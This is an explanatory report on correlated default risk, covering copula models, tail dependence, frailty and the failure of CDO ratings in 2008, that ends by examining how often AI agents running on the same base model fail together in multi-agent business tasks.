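Moving from independence to ρ = 0.2 multiplies the chance of ten defaults by almost 100,000. Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies it by only another three or four. When estimating this chance, assuming independence is a far worse mistake than choosing the wrong one of these two correlations.

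### Vasicek's limit in bank capital rules

Banks need enough capital to survive bad years, and they can use the large-pool limit to estimate how bad those years could be. Suppose a bank wants to survive all but the worst year in 1,000. In the model, that year has M = −3.09. With p = 1% and ρ = 0.2, the formula for p(M) gives a default rate of 14.6%. If the bank recovers half of each defaulted loan, it loses 7.3 cents for every dollar lent, compared with half a cent in an average year.

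A normal distribution would badly understate such losses. In Vasicek's example, with p = 1% and ρ = 0.4, the default rate has a standard deviation of 2.77 percentage points. The default rate in a 1-in-1,000 year is about 32%, which is 11 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would put it at just under 10%, only 3.1 standard deviations above the mean.

Regulators wanted a rule that sets a capital charge for each loan from that loan's own characteristics, without examining the rest of the bank's portfolio. This is difficult because a loan's contribution to a disaster depends on what else defaults at the same time. *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* (Gordy, 2002) showed that such a rule can work under two conditions. A single common factor must drive all the correlation, and no loan may make up more than a tiny share of the portfolio. Each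 loan's charge then depends only on its expected loss in the chosen bad year, and the bank can add up the charges.

Heitfield (2008), in *Parameter Uncertainty and the Credit Risk of Collateralized Debt Obligations*, reports that the Basel II capital rules and the three largest rating agencies for CDOs used models of this family. Gordy's result can be used to build a portfolio measure from single-loan ratings, but this also requires a value of ρ, which no single rating contains. If a bank has lent heavily to one industry with its own ups and downs, that industry's condition is a second common factor, and the charges on individual loans no longer sum to the right total. Gordy found a simple correction for a portfolio with too few loans but none for a second factor.

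### Why ρ and φ are different numbers

To convert the latent correlation ρ into the failure correlation φ, start with the probability that both hidden variables fall below the threshold. For p = 1% and ρ = 0.5, the two-variable normal distribution gives 0.001294. Then apply the definition of φ:

φ = (0.001294 − 0.0001) / (0.01 × 0.99) = 0.12.

A latent correlation of ρ = 0.5 therefore corresponds to a failure correlation of only φ = 0.12, and ρ = 0.2 corresponds to φ = 0.024. φ is smaller because two companies' hidden variables usually move together without either company coming near default, and φ does not reflect that movement.

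Mixing up φ and ρ can make the risk of many loans defaulting together look much too low. Suppose an analyst correctly measures φ = 0.12 but enters it in the formula as ρ. For a large pool, the calculated chance that more than 10% of the loans default is then 0.06% instead of 2.2%, almost forty times too low.

The conversion also depends on p. With ρ fixed at 0.2, φ is about 0.08 for loans with a 10% default probability, 0.024 at 1% and 0.006 at 0.1%. Joint default is 1.7 times as likely as under independence at 10%, 3.4 times at 1% and 6.9 times at 0.1%, so the lower φ doesn't mean that safer loans are closer to independent. A φ measured on risky loans therefore can't be applied directly to safe ones.

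φ depends even on the length of the period. In one of Li's examples, two companies have a fixed copula parameter of 0.1, but φ is 0.021 for a six-month period and 0.038 for a twelve-month period.

### Tail dependence

The Gaussian copula has a weakness that ρ does not reveal. Tail dependence is the tendency of units to reach extreme outcomes together, measured in the limit of ever more extreme events. Defaults happen when the hidden variables are very low, so the relevant measure is the lower one:

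λ = lim (u → 0) P(U₂ ≤ u | U₁ ≤ u) = lim (u → 0) C(u, u)/u.

U₁ and U₂ are the percentiles of the two hidden variables. λ is the limit, as u shrinks towards zero, of the chance that the second borrower's outcome is in its worst fraction u, given that the first borrower's is too.

For the Gaussian copula, λ is zero whenever ρ is below 1. To see why, suppose the first hidden variable equals some very low value x. The second is then normal with mean ρx and standard deviation √(1−ρ²). It falls below x with probability

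Φ( (x − ρx) / √(1−ρ²) ) = Φ( x·√((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)) ).

As x goes to minus infinity, so does the term in brackets, and the probability goes to zero. λ is twice the limit of this probability, so it is also zero. With ρ = 0.5, when the first variable is −4, the expected value of the second is only −2. This gap widens as the first variable falls further, while the spread of the second stays the same.

The Student-t copula starts with correlated normal variables, as the Gaussian copula does, but multiplies all of them by the same random number, √(ν/W). W is a positive random variable with a chi-squared distribution, and ν, its number of degrees of freedom, controls how widely the multiplier varies. A small ν allows occasional very large multipliers, and as ν grows the copula approaches the Gaussian one. When W is tiny, the large multiplier stretches every borrower's hidden variable at once and pushes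 many of them past their thresholds.

With ν = 4 and p = 1%, a loan's default probability is about 0.03% when W is at its median. In one year out of 100, W is low enough to raise this to 15% or more. Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, suggest interpreting such a shock as a global influence, such as a change in the banking system's liquidity and risk appetite. Because the shock affects every loan, defaults remain dependent under the t copula even when ρ is zero.

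For the t copula,

λ = 2·t( −√((ν+1)(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)) ),

where t is the distribution function of a Student-t variable with ν+1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, λ is 0.25. The next table compares the two copulas before the limit.

| Individual default probability | Chance the second loan defaults if the first does: Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | Student-t, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 38% |
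| 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit as p goes to 0 | 0% | 25% |

The choice of copula hardly matters for risky loans, but it changes the answer by a factor of five for very safe ones. Donnelly and Embrechts therefore insist that the problem matters in practice, not only in the limit.

Frey and McNeil simulated the effect on a pool of 10,000 loans with p = 0.5% and ρ = 0.038. On average, 50 loans default under either copula. In the worst 1% of simulated years, the Gaussian model produced at least 157 defaults and the t model with ν = 4 produced at least 1,074. Even with ν = 50, where the t copula is close to Gaussian, the t model produced at least 261.

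In a safer pool, with a default probability of p = 0.06%, the t model gave 3 defaults at the 95th percentile, compared with 14 for the Gaussian model. At the 99th percentile, it gave 126, compared with 21. A lender who checked only the 95th percentile, or the 1-in-20 year, would have mistaken the more dangerous pool for the safer one.

Part of this gap comes from holding ρ fixed while φ changes. For p = 1% and ρ = 0.5, φ is 0.12 under the Gaussian copula and 0.28 under the t copula with ν = 4, so the t model has more dependence overall. When Frey and McNeil held p and φ fixed instead, the 99th percentile for the 10,000 loans with p = 0.5% was 155 defaults under the Gaussian model, 154 under the t model, and 148 and 158 under two other models. Hamerle and Rösch similarly found in *Misspecified copulas in credit risk models* that fitting the wrong copula can bias the estimated parameters but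 still forecast losses adequately.

This is only partly reassuring, because Frey and McNeil had to set ν to 100 to match such a low φ, which leaves a t copula with very little tail dependence. Their result supports measuring φ directly, since φ determines much of what happens up to about the 99th percentile, though not in more extreme years.

Frey and McNeil also derived the worst case for a given p and φ, in which the whole pool occasionally defaults at once and the loans are otherwise independent. The outage fleet described earlier, where all 100 agents stop about one day in 405, is this worst case for p = 1% and φ = 0.245. In the worst case for loans with p = 1% and φ = 0.024, the whole pool would default at once about once in 4,100 years. In the Gaussian model with the same p and φ, even half of a large pool would default only about once in 10 million years. A few decades of default data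 would not be enough to distinguish the two models.

### Frailty

Lenders can include observable common factors, such as unemployment and interest rates, in each borrower's default probability. Even after this adjustment, defaults are not independent if the borrowers also share an influence that nobody has measured. Statisticians call such an influence frailty, a term from medical research, where patients with the same records can differ in unrecorded ways that affect their survival.

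The standard study for corporate debt is *Frailty Correlated Default* (2009) by Duffie, Eckner, Horel and Saita. They found evidence of a hidden common factor in the defaults of US companies, even after accounting for the observable factors that best predicted each company's default. Models that left out this hidden factor understated the chance of extreme losses.

A hidden factor can make many defaults at once far more likely. Suppose a lender has 100 loans that look identical, all made in the same year, and has correctly estimated a 1% average default probability for the current economic conditions. Unknown to the lender, lending standards were lax in one year out of ten. Loans from a lax year default with probability 5.5%, and loans from other years with probability 0.5%, so the average is still 1%. But the chance of ten or more defaults is about 1 in 200, while a lender who assumed independence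 would calculate 1 in 13 million.

The Gaussian model's M can be a frailty factor, because the formula works whether or not anyone observes M. Frey and McNeil show that practically all the hidden-variable models in use can be rewritten in the form of the lending example, where the probability of default depends on common factors and defaults are independent once those factors are known. A factor that can be detected only through defaults is hard to estimate. In the example, the lax lending leaves no trace in nine years out of ten, so a lender with a short record might never see it.

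Frailty can also look like contagion. Before any defaults in the example, each loan has a 1% default probability. Once one defaults, the chance that it came from a lax year rises from 10% to 55%, and the default probability of every other loan rises to 3.25%. These probabilities rise because the default is evidence about the year in which all the borrowers got their loans, not because it harmed the other borrowers, so rescuing the first borrower would not make the rest any safer.

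## How the ratings of mortgage securities failed in 2008

Before 2008, banks turned risky American mortgages into securities that investors considered almost free of risk. Agencies rated these securities with copula models like those described above, or with simpler, earlier methods. They had very little evidence about how strongly mortgage defaults were linked.

### From mortgages to CDOs of CDOs

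The process had up to four steps:

1. A bank made home loans and sold them to a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that would survive if the bank went bankrupt.
2. The vehicle paid for the loans by issuing mortgage bonds, and used the homeowners' repayments to pay the bondholders. It sold the bonds in tranches, from a first-loss "equity" tranche through a middle or "mezzanine" tranche to a senior one.
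3. Mezzanine tranches were hard to sell because they were too risky for cautious investors and not risky enough for hedge funds. A second vehicle therefore bought mezzanine tranches from many mortgage deals and issued its own tranches against them. This was a mortgage CDO.
4. A third vehicle could do the same with the mezzanine tranches of many CDOs, which produced a CDO-squared.

Donnelly and Embrechts give typical sizes of 5% for the equity tranche, 15% for the mezzanine and 80% for the senior. If a $100 million pool of mortgages loses $12 million, the equity investors lose their whole $5 million, the mezzanine investors lose $7 million of their $15 million, and the senior investors lose nothing. If half the value of each defaulted mortgage can be recovered, 40% of the mortgages have to default before the senior investors lose anything.

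For some years, Standard & Poor's (S&P) rated a tranche AAA, the highest grade, if its estimated chance of default within ten years was at most 0.36%, the historical rate for AAA corporate bonds. Wojtowicz's *CDOs and the Financial Crisis* gives the example of a pool of 100 bonds rated BBB-, the lowest investment grade, each with a 10% chance of default over ten years. With a latent correlation of 0.125 and an average recovery of half, the pool loses more than 19.45% of its value in 0.36% of cases. A tranche that takes losses only beyond that point therefore qualifies for AAA, and it makes up about 80% of the pool.

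This reasoning is not fraudulent. The senior tranche loses money only if roughly 39 or more of the 100 bonds default, which is much less likely than the default of any one bond. But the reasoning led to a very large supply of top ratings. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, found that 84% of the rated value of the CDOs they studied was AAA, compared with 12% for corporate bonds.

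Repackaging the mezzanine tranches into CDOs produced more AAA securities, but these were much more fragile than the original ones. The table shows a hypothetical case in which every mortgage pool loses the same percentage, and the mortgage deals and the CDOs all have tranches of 5%, 15% and 80%.

| Loss on the mortgages | Loss on the mezzanine mortgage bonds | Loss on the senior mortgage bonds | Loss on the senior tranche of the mortgage CDO |
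|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 12% | 47% | 0% | 33% |
| 16% | 73% | 0% | 67% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When mortgage losses reach 20%, the original senior bonds have lost nothing, but the senior tranche of the CDO is worthless. The senior tranche of a CDO-squared, which adds one more round of repackaging, would lose nothing at a mortgage loss of 6.2% and be worthless at 8%.

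The CDO looks much safer if the losses fall on only a few pools. If a tenth of the mortgage pools lose 20% and the rest lose less than 5%, the CDO loses a tenth of its collateral, and its own equity and mezzanine tranches absorb the whole loss. Its AAA rating therefore depended on the mortgage pools not suffering large losses at the same time.

Coval and colleagues give the example of a pool of two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default. If the bonds are uncorrelated, the junior tranche, which fails if either bond defaults, has a 19% chance of failing. Combining this tranche with an identical one from another pool creates a new senior tranche that fails only if both junior tranches fail. If the two pools are independent, the new tranche has a 3.6% chance of failing. If the junior tranches always failed together, that chance would be 19%, and the repackaging would not have reduced the risk.

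By 2006, this kind of repackaging had become normal. CDOs backed by other structured securities grew from 2.6% of the value of all securitizations in 1998 to 55% in 2006, according to Moody's figures cited by Coval and colleagues. Over roughly the same period, annual lending to subprime borrowers, those with poor credit records, grew from $97 billion to about $600 billion.

### What the agencies assumed about correlation

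The three major agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, all allowed for correlation between mortgages. Until 2004, Moody's did this with a diversity score. Its analysts modeled the real pool as a smaller number of larger, independent loans, and the diversity score was that number. For example, if 100 loans each have a 5% default probability and the pool has a diversity score of 20, the analyst treats it as 20 independent loans, each five times as large. The chance that at least a quarter of the pool defaults is then about 1 in 390, compared with about 1 in 55 billion for 100 independent loans.

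The diversity score uses the same idea as the earlier calculation, in which 100 agents with φ = 0.05 had as much spread as 17 independent ones. It can match the spread of losses without allowing for very bad years that hit every loan. With a score of 20, the chance that at least half the pool defaults is about 1 in 88 million. In a large pool, a Gaussian copula with the same default probability and φ (about 0.04, or ρ = 0.15) gives a chance of about 1 in 100,000.

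S&P and Fitch used simulations based on the Gaussian copula, and Moody's adopted the method in 2004. The simulations allowed for bad years, but analysts had to choose the correlations. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports that S&P assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage bonds of the same type when it introduced its CDO software in 2001, the same value it used for two companies in the same industry. The agencies had little data on how mortgage bonds default together, so their analysts set these values largely by judgement.

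A mortgage bond is unlike a company, however, because it already represents a large pool of mortgages. Pooling averages out the bad luck of individual homeowners, such as illness or divorce, and leaves mainly the influences that affect all of them, such as house prices. Mezzanine tranches of different pools can therefore be far more correlated with each other than the individual mortgages in those pools are.

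In the earlier loan example, with p = 1% and ρ = 0.2, there is a 0.42% chance that more than 10% of the loans in a very large pool default. Suppose a CDO owns tranches from many such pools, and each tranche fails when more than 10% of the loans in its pool default. If all the pools depend on one national housing market, the tranches all fail in the same years. A senior CDO tranche that can withstand the failure of up to a fifth of its collateral then also has a 0.42% chance of default. An analyst who assumed a correlation of 0.3 between the collateral tranches would calculate 0.02%, about a twentieth of the correct figure.

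Real mortgage pools were not perfectly linked, since house prices can rise in one region while falling in another. But Coval and colleagues point out that the pools overlapped heavily in region and year of lending.

Historical data offered little protection against this error. MacKenzie and Spears note that subprime mortgage bonds dated only from the 1990s, so their whole record came from a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one fairly mild recession. On a conference call in March 2007, Fitch's staff told the investment firm First Pacific Advisors that their model assumed house prices would keep rising by a low or middle single-digit percentage each year, as they had for 50 years. They said that if prices instead fell by 1% or 2% a year for a long period, the model would break down completely and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

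### How small errors became large ones

An error in estimating a bond's default probability has a limited effect on that bond's rating. Coval and colleagues simulated the effect of the same error on a CDO. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and a bond that defaulted recovered half its value. In each pool, a junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool's value, a mezzanine tranche absorbed the next 6%, and a senior tranche absorbed the rest. They then combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it into tranches of the same proportions.

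Every tranche was rated under baseline assumptions and again with one assumption changed at a time. In the table, ratings run from AAA (highest) through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC and CC to C (lowest), and anything below BBB- is "junk".

| Tranche | Baseline: correlation 0.20, default probability 5% | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% | Default probability 12.5% |
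|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, mezzanine | BBB- | BB- | B+ | B+ | CCC | CC |
| CDO, senior | AAA | A+ | BBB- | AAA | A+ | BBB- |
| CDO-squared, mezzanine | AAA | B+ | C | BBB- | off the scale | off the scale |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | B- |

Raising the default probability from 5% to 7.5% lowers the bonds by only two grades, from BB+ to BB-, but lowers the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared by nine, from AAA to BBB-. The senior tranche of the CDO-squared keeps its AAA rating when the default probability doubles to 10%, so an analyst who tested it at that level would have found nothing wrong, but its rating drops straight to B- at 12.5%.

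Changing the correlation between mortgage defaults changes how the expected loss on a pool is split among the tranches, but not the total. In the simulation, higher correlation makes the junior tranche more valuable and the senior tranche less valuable. An investor could therefore be right about the average performance of the mortgages and still be badly wrong about the AAA tranche.

Coval and colleagues call the baseline value of 0.20 a default correlation, but their published results match a model in which 0.20 is the weight on the common factor, which corresponds to a latent correlation of only ρ = 0.04. With ρ = 0.20, the senior tranche of the CDO would have a little over a 1% chance of default in five years, more than ten times the limit for AAA. The correlations of 0.40 and 0.60 in the table likewise correspond to ρ = 0.16 and 0.36. The simulation still shows how errors grow, but it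 makes the baseline CDO look safer than the stated correlation would imply.

Wojtowicz finds the same fragility with a latent correlation of 0.125. When the ten-year default probability of the bonds doubles from 10% to 20%, the chance of default rises from 0.36% to 6.2% for the AAA tranche of the CDO and to 32% for the AAA tranche of the CDO-squared. In the same model, if the first default in the pool comes after three months, the default probability of each remaining bond rises to about 13%, because such an early default is evidence of a bad common factor. The AAA tranche of the CDO would then merit only AA-, and that of the CDO-squared only BBB+.

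Heitfield calculated how accurate the best possible estimates of the correlation could be, which limits how far the agencies could have reduced such errors by estimating more carefully. The main example is a senior tranche of a CDO backed by 100 bonds, where each bond has a 5% default probability and the true correlation, ρ, is 0.20. An analyst who used 0.15 instead would understate the tranche's risk by more than half, and one who used 0.25 would overstate it by 75%.

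Default records are too short to rule out errors of this size. Moody's data on corporate bonds, among the best available, began in 1970 and by 2008 covered seven separate five-year periods, with about 400 companies per rating grade. Heitfield simulated estimates from five periods with 400 bonds each:

| | True default probability | Range of 90% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds, medium quality | 5.0% | 3.0% to 8.0% |
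| Senior tranche backed by them | 1.07% | 0.41% to 2.5% |
| Bonds, high quality | 1.0% | 0.48% to 2.0% |
| Senior tranche backed by them | 1.29% | 0.33% to 3.9% |

The upper end of the range is less than three times the lower end for the medium-quality bonds, but about twelve times for the senior tranche backed by high-quality bonds. Safer collateral makes a tranche harder to rate because there are fewer defaults to learn from. These ranges are best cases, since Heitfield assumes the analyst has the right model and only has to estimate its parameters.

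More observations per year would not have solved the problem either, because defaults in the same period share a common factor. A thousand mortgages observed through one housing boom provide only one observation of that factor. Analysts of corporate debt can supplement default records with share prices, which show how companies' fortunes move together even when none defaults, but homeowners have no share price. For mortgage bonds and similar collateral, Moody's relied almost entirely on past rating changes, most of them from good years.

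### How an agency departed from its own model

The agencies did not always follow their models, so even a well-calibrated model would not have determined the ratings. Griffin and Tang obtained data from one of the three major agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each CDO, they compared the share of the pool that the agency's model allowed to be rated AAA with the share that was actually rated AAA.

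The agency's model was fairly ordinary. Its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of a simple Gaussian copula simulation that Griffin and Tang wrote, but only 0.49 with the AAA shares the agency actually granted. In 84% of cases the agency granted a larger AAA share than the model supported, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. These adjustments made very different CDOs look alike. In the fifth of CDOs where the model supported the least AAA, it supported 43% of the pool and the agency granted 69%. Where the model already supported 85%, the agency added almost nothing.

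An agency can have good reasons to depart from its model, such as a CDO's experienced manager, insurance, or a bank's promise of emergency cash, none of which entered the model. Griffin and Tang found that these features did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger upward adjustments also had more downgrades later, so the adjustments did not reflect better information about risk.

The agency also applied a looser standard than the one it published. Before April 2007, only 1.4% of the AAA-rated CDOs met its stated default limit for AAA, and more than nine in ten met only the limit for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that, with the published limit and no adjustments, the average AAA tranche would have received a BBB rating, a difference in value of $86 billion across the 916 CDOs. All the model data came from one agency, so the other two may have behaved differently.

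### The losses

The ratings collapsed quickly once subprime borrowers began to default. In 2007, Moody's downgraded 31% of all the tranches it had rated in CDOs of mortgage bonds and other asset-backed securities, including 14% of those it had originally rated AAA. An index of 20 BBB-rated subprime mortgage bonds fell from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. CDOs made from such bonds had little chance of surviving. Of 30 AAA-rated tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 were downgraded to junk.

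By the end of July 2009, only 37% of the AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's sample were still in place, and 31% had dropped all the way to CC. The damage varied greatly with the collateral:

| Type of CDO | Average rating of the collateral | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | BB- | 24% |
| Corporate loans | B+ | 30% |
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgage bonds | A- | 79% |
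| Tranches of other CDOs | BBB | 63% |

The CDOs with the best-rated collateral did worst. Timing explains part of the gap, because many of the corporate-bond CDOs had been issued before 2002 and Moody's was still reviewing its ratings of the corporate-loan CDOs. But timing cannot easily explain all of it.

A few large institutions bore much of the loss. According to MacKenzie and Spears, four of them lost $115 billion on CDOs of asset-backed securities: $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS. The banks had often kept the senior tranches. Capital rules encouraged this, since a bank needed only half as much capital for an AAA security as for other investment-grade debt.

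### The dispute over blame

Salmon's 2009 article presented the Gaussian copula as the formula that killed Wall Street. The model has serious faults. It makes extreme defaults nearly independent, and traders who fitted it to market prices needed a different correlation for each tranche of the same pool, although the correlation should be a property of the pool. Donnelly and Embrechts argue that many companies would have avoided AAA tranches if they had tested them with a copula that allows more extreme losses. Their argument is reasonable, because an AAA tranche with a 0.36% default probability depends on events beyond the 99th percentile, where the choice of copula can matter a great deal even if φ is right. But they blame the crisis on careless use of the formula and the market that rewarded such use, rather than on the formula itself.

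The pattern of losses is also evidence against the formula being the main cause. The agencies used it for corporate CDOs too, and those performed much better. MacKenzie and Spears found that the specialists who used it most intensively, on the trading desks for corporate CDOs, lost sums on the order of a billion dollars, whereas it takes losses of $20 billion or more to bring down a global bank. The mortgage CDOs that did so much damage usually belonged to other departments, which did little modelling of their own. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used, he got a blank stare, as the firm had relied on the agencies.

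Specialists knew before the crisis that the model was flawed. Embrechts had pointed out its weakness for extreme events in the 1999 talk that Li attended. In May 2005, after S&P cut Ford and General Motors to junk, hedges based on the model increased investors' losses instead of reducing them, and the *Wall Street Journal* described the model's limits on its front page. In 2006, Brigo and colleagues published a warning about its use, and practitioners held a London conference called "Credit Correlation: Life after Copulas". Of the eight modellers MacKenzie and Spears interviewed before the crisis, five gave an opinion of the model, and all five acknowledged problems with it. Traders kept using it partly because accountants accepted its results as grounds for booking a trade's expected profit immediately, which raised that year's bonuses.

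Most of these warnings concerned the pricing of corporate CDOs, and someone who took them seriously could still have believed that American house prices would not fall nationwide. For mortgage securities, Brigo and colleagues themselves blamed the data more than the models. They had seen the documents for one huge pool in which more than 2% of the properties were of unknown type. A better copula would not have helped an analyst who did not know what the collateral was.

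MacKenzie and Spears give more weight to organization and incentives. Each agency had one group that rated mortgage bonds and another that rated CDOs. The CDO group took the first group's ratings as inputs and treated the bonds much like corporate debt, so neither group was responsible for checking whether all the mortgage bonds might fail for the same reason. Issuers could also download the agencies' software and search for the highest-yielding collateral that would still produce a large AAA tranche. The bonds with the highest yields were usually those that other investors considered riskiest for their rating. The model became less accurate as issuers relied on it more in this way, because they were selecting the risks it missed.

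Wojtowicz's more basic objection is that even a perfectly accurate rating measures only how likely a security is to default, or how much it is likely to lose, and not when the losses come. A single company can fail in a good year because of bad management, but a senior tranche of a large pool fails almost only when the whole economy is doing badly. Investors can least afford losses then, so they should demand a higher return for holding the tranche. In Wojtowicz's model, a BBB- corporate bond should pay 1.1 percentage points a year above the risk-free rate, an equally risky CDO tranche 3.2 points, and an equally risky CDO-squared tranche 8.0 points. An investor who assumed that equal ratings deserved equal returns would accept far too low a return on the tranches.

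The agencies encouraged that assumption. S&P stated in 2007 that its AAA rating should mean the same credit quality for a corporate bond as for a securitized one. Wojtowicz's argument explains why investors were underpaid for the risk, but it cannot explain why so many AAA tranches defaulted or nearly did. Either the estimates of default risk must have been wrong, or the crisis must have been extraordinarily unlikely.

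The president of S&P, Deven Sharma, defended the ratings by telling Congress in October 2008 that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening. The crisis alone cannot refute this, because a wave of defaults could come from a rare shock to all the mortgages at once or from default probabilities that had been set too low. Griffin and Tang's evidence is more damaging to the defence, because it shows that the agency had set aside its own model and published limits before the crisis began. On balance, the inputs and the incentives explain more of the failure than the choice of copula does. The estimates of both correlation and individual default risk were weak, the latter because lending standards fell and borrowers came to owe more than their homes were worth.

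### Claims that could be tested outside finance

Much of this history is peculiar to mortgages, but some of it should hold wherever people rate units one at a time and then rely on large numbers of them, as with AI agents. The following claims could each turn out to be false in a new setting:

- **Groups are more correlated than their members.** If any two units have a failure correlation of φ = 0.02, the failure rates of two separate groups of 100 units have a correlation of about 0.67. Comparing groups can therefore reveal a common factor that is nearly invisible in pairs. If the failure rates of large groups turn out to be almost uncorrelated, the common factor is weak.
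- **Calm periods give correlations that are too low.** An analyst can estimate φ from an ordinary period, predict how often many units will fail together, and compare the prediction with a later period of stress. The claim fails if the prediction holds up.
- **The safest-looking combinations have the least reliable ratings.** Relative errors in predicted joint failure should grow as the predicted probability falls. Testing this takes many combinations or deliberate stress tests, because the failures in question are rare.
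- **People exploit a rating once it decides what they may sell or do.** Ratings should then bunch just above the required threshold, and the units there should perform worse than their scores imply. Without bunching or worse performance, there is little sign of gaming.
- **Separate raters overlook shared causes.** If one team rates the parts and another rates the whole using only those ratings, their estimates of joint failure should be less accurate than those of a team that can examine what the parts have in common. An organization could check this by giving both kinds of team the same past cases.

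## How often agents on the same base model fail together

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, who preregistered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis. Other studies compare far more models, but mostly on exam-style questions, and they seldom include two copies of the same model.

### Two agents, with one model changed

In each of the experiment's 18,000 missions, two agents worked on a small business task, with the first handing its output to the second. Retail missions involved adding up orders, applying a refund policy or enforcing a cap on promotions. Financial missions involved checking transaction limits, screening against a watchlist or including a mandatory disclaimer. Fixed code checked whether each agent had broken a hard rule of its task, so that the judge wouldn't share the agents' blind spots.

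The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The second ran on another copy of Mistral Small, the weaker Ministral 8B from the same vendor, or Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each pairing ran 6,000 missions.

| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both fail if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 0.92 |
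| Same vendor, different model | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 0.75 |
| Different vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 0.82 |

With two copies of Mistral Small, at least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90%. When the first agent failed, the second got its own part right only 8% of the time.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the pairs by their odds ratios because φ has a ceiling when two agents fail at different rates. Ministral failed much more often than Mistral Small, so φ for this same-vendor pair could not exceed 0.79, and it was lower than φ for the different-vendor pair. Odds ratios have no such ceiling. The odds ratio is the second agent's odds of failing when the first fails, divided by its odds of failing when the first succeeds, so it is 1 if the agents are independent. For the two copies, the odds were about 11.5 to 1 when the first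 failed and 1 to 69 when it succeeded, which gives a ratio of nearly 800.

They also ran two smaller tests in which no agent saw another's output. In one, three workers did the same mission separately, and fixed code took a majority vote. In the other, two agents worked in parallel.

| Odds ratio (approximate) | Same model | Same vendor | Different vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | 784 | 131 | 107 |
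| Majority vote | 142 | 42 | 26 |
| Parallel | 155 | 30 | 19 |

Changing the second agent's model reduced the association in all three layouts, and all six comparisons with the same-model pairs were statistically significant. Also changing the vendor made little further difference. The odds ratio was a bit lower with Gemma than with Ministral in every layout, but the gap was statistically clear only in the parallel layout, where another measure of overlap showed no difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that correlation would fall at both steps, and they report that the prediction failed for the second. The experiment used only one model for each choice of vendor, so it can't rule out a modest vendor effect.

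Two of the three workers in the majority-vote test ran on Mistral Small throughout, and only the third worker's model changed, so the unchanged pair served as a control. If a harder batch of missions or a problem at the hosting company had caused the differences, the pair's results should have changed too. But whichever model the third worker used, both workers in the pair failed on 83% to 85% of the missions that at least one of them failed, and none of 15 statistical comparisons found a significant change.

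### What the tasks cause and what the model adds

Agents running on Mistral Small and Gemma, which come from different companies, failed together more than twice as often as they would if their failures were independent. The handoff explains part of this, since a bad output from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But it can't explain the joint failures in the parallel layout, where even the least associated pair had an odds ratio of about 19.

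A simpler explanation is that some tasks are hard for every model. Suppose 6% of tasks are hard for all models, 4% are hard only for model A, and another 4% are hard only for model B. If an agent has a 90% chance of failing a task that is hard for its model and never fails the rest, every agent has a 9% chance of failure overall.

| Two agents on the same task | Both fail | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.8% | 0 |
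| One on model A, one on model B | 4.9% | 0.49 |
| Both on model A | 8.1% | 0.89 |

Sharing tasks raises the rate of joint failure from the 0.8% expected if failures were independent to 4.9%, and sharing a model raises it further to 8.1%. An analyst who compared the 8.1% for two copies of the same model only with the 0.8% would wrongly attribute the whole increase to the shared model.

In the handoff experiment, two copies of Mistral Small failed together 21.6 percentage points more often than they would if their failures were independent. For Mistral Small paired with Gemma, the excess was 19.1 points, so most of it did not require a shared model. The handoff itself raises both figures, so the majority-vote test better shows how much a shared model contributes. In that test, of the missions that at least one of two workers failed, both failed 83% when they shared a model and 64% when one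 ran on Gemma. Switching one worker to Gemma therefore roughly doubled the share of these missions on which one worker was right, from 17% to 36%.

The agents also had the same settings, including a limit of 160 output tokens (short pieces of text). In a supplementary run with a Meta model, these settings produced 1,352 empty responses in 2,000 missions. Switching to a different model may not prevent a shared limit from cutting off answers.

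Bhardwaj and colleagues consider differences in ability the most serious threat to their interpretation, because replacing a model changes both which tasks an agent fails and how many it fails. This is clearly a problem for Ministral. It is less of a problem for Gemma, which failed about as often as Mistral Small in the handoff test, although a second agent's failure rate in that test depends partly on the first agent's work.

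*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared models of similar ability on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions. Repeated answers from the best model had a failure correlation of 0.80. Six different models with accuracies between 74% and 87% had an average pairwise correlation of 0.42. Different models therefore showed about half as much failure correlation as copies of the same model.

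Some of that half may come from gaps in knowledge that the models share, rather than from inherently hard questions, because companies train their models on much of the same text. Neither experiment shows how much each cause contributes, but an operator deciding whether to switch to another company's model may not need to know, because switching would fix neither.

Errors in a test can also make models appear to fail together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models tested got the same 160 of more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions wrong. If the official answer to one of those questions is mistaken, every model that answers correctly will be marked wrong.

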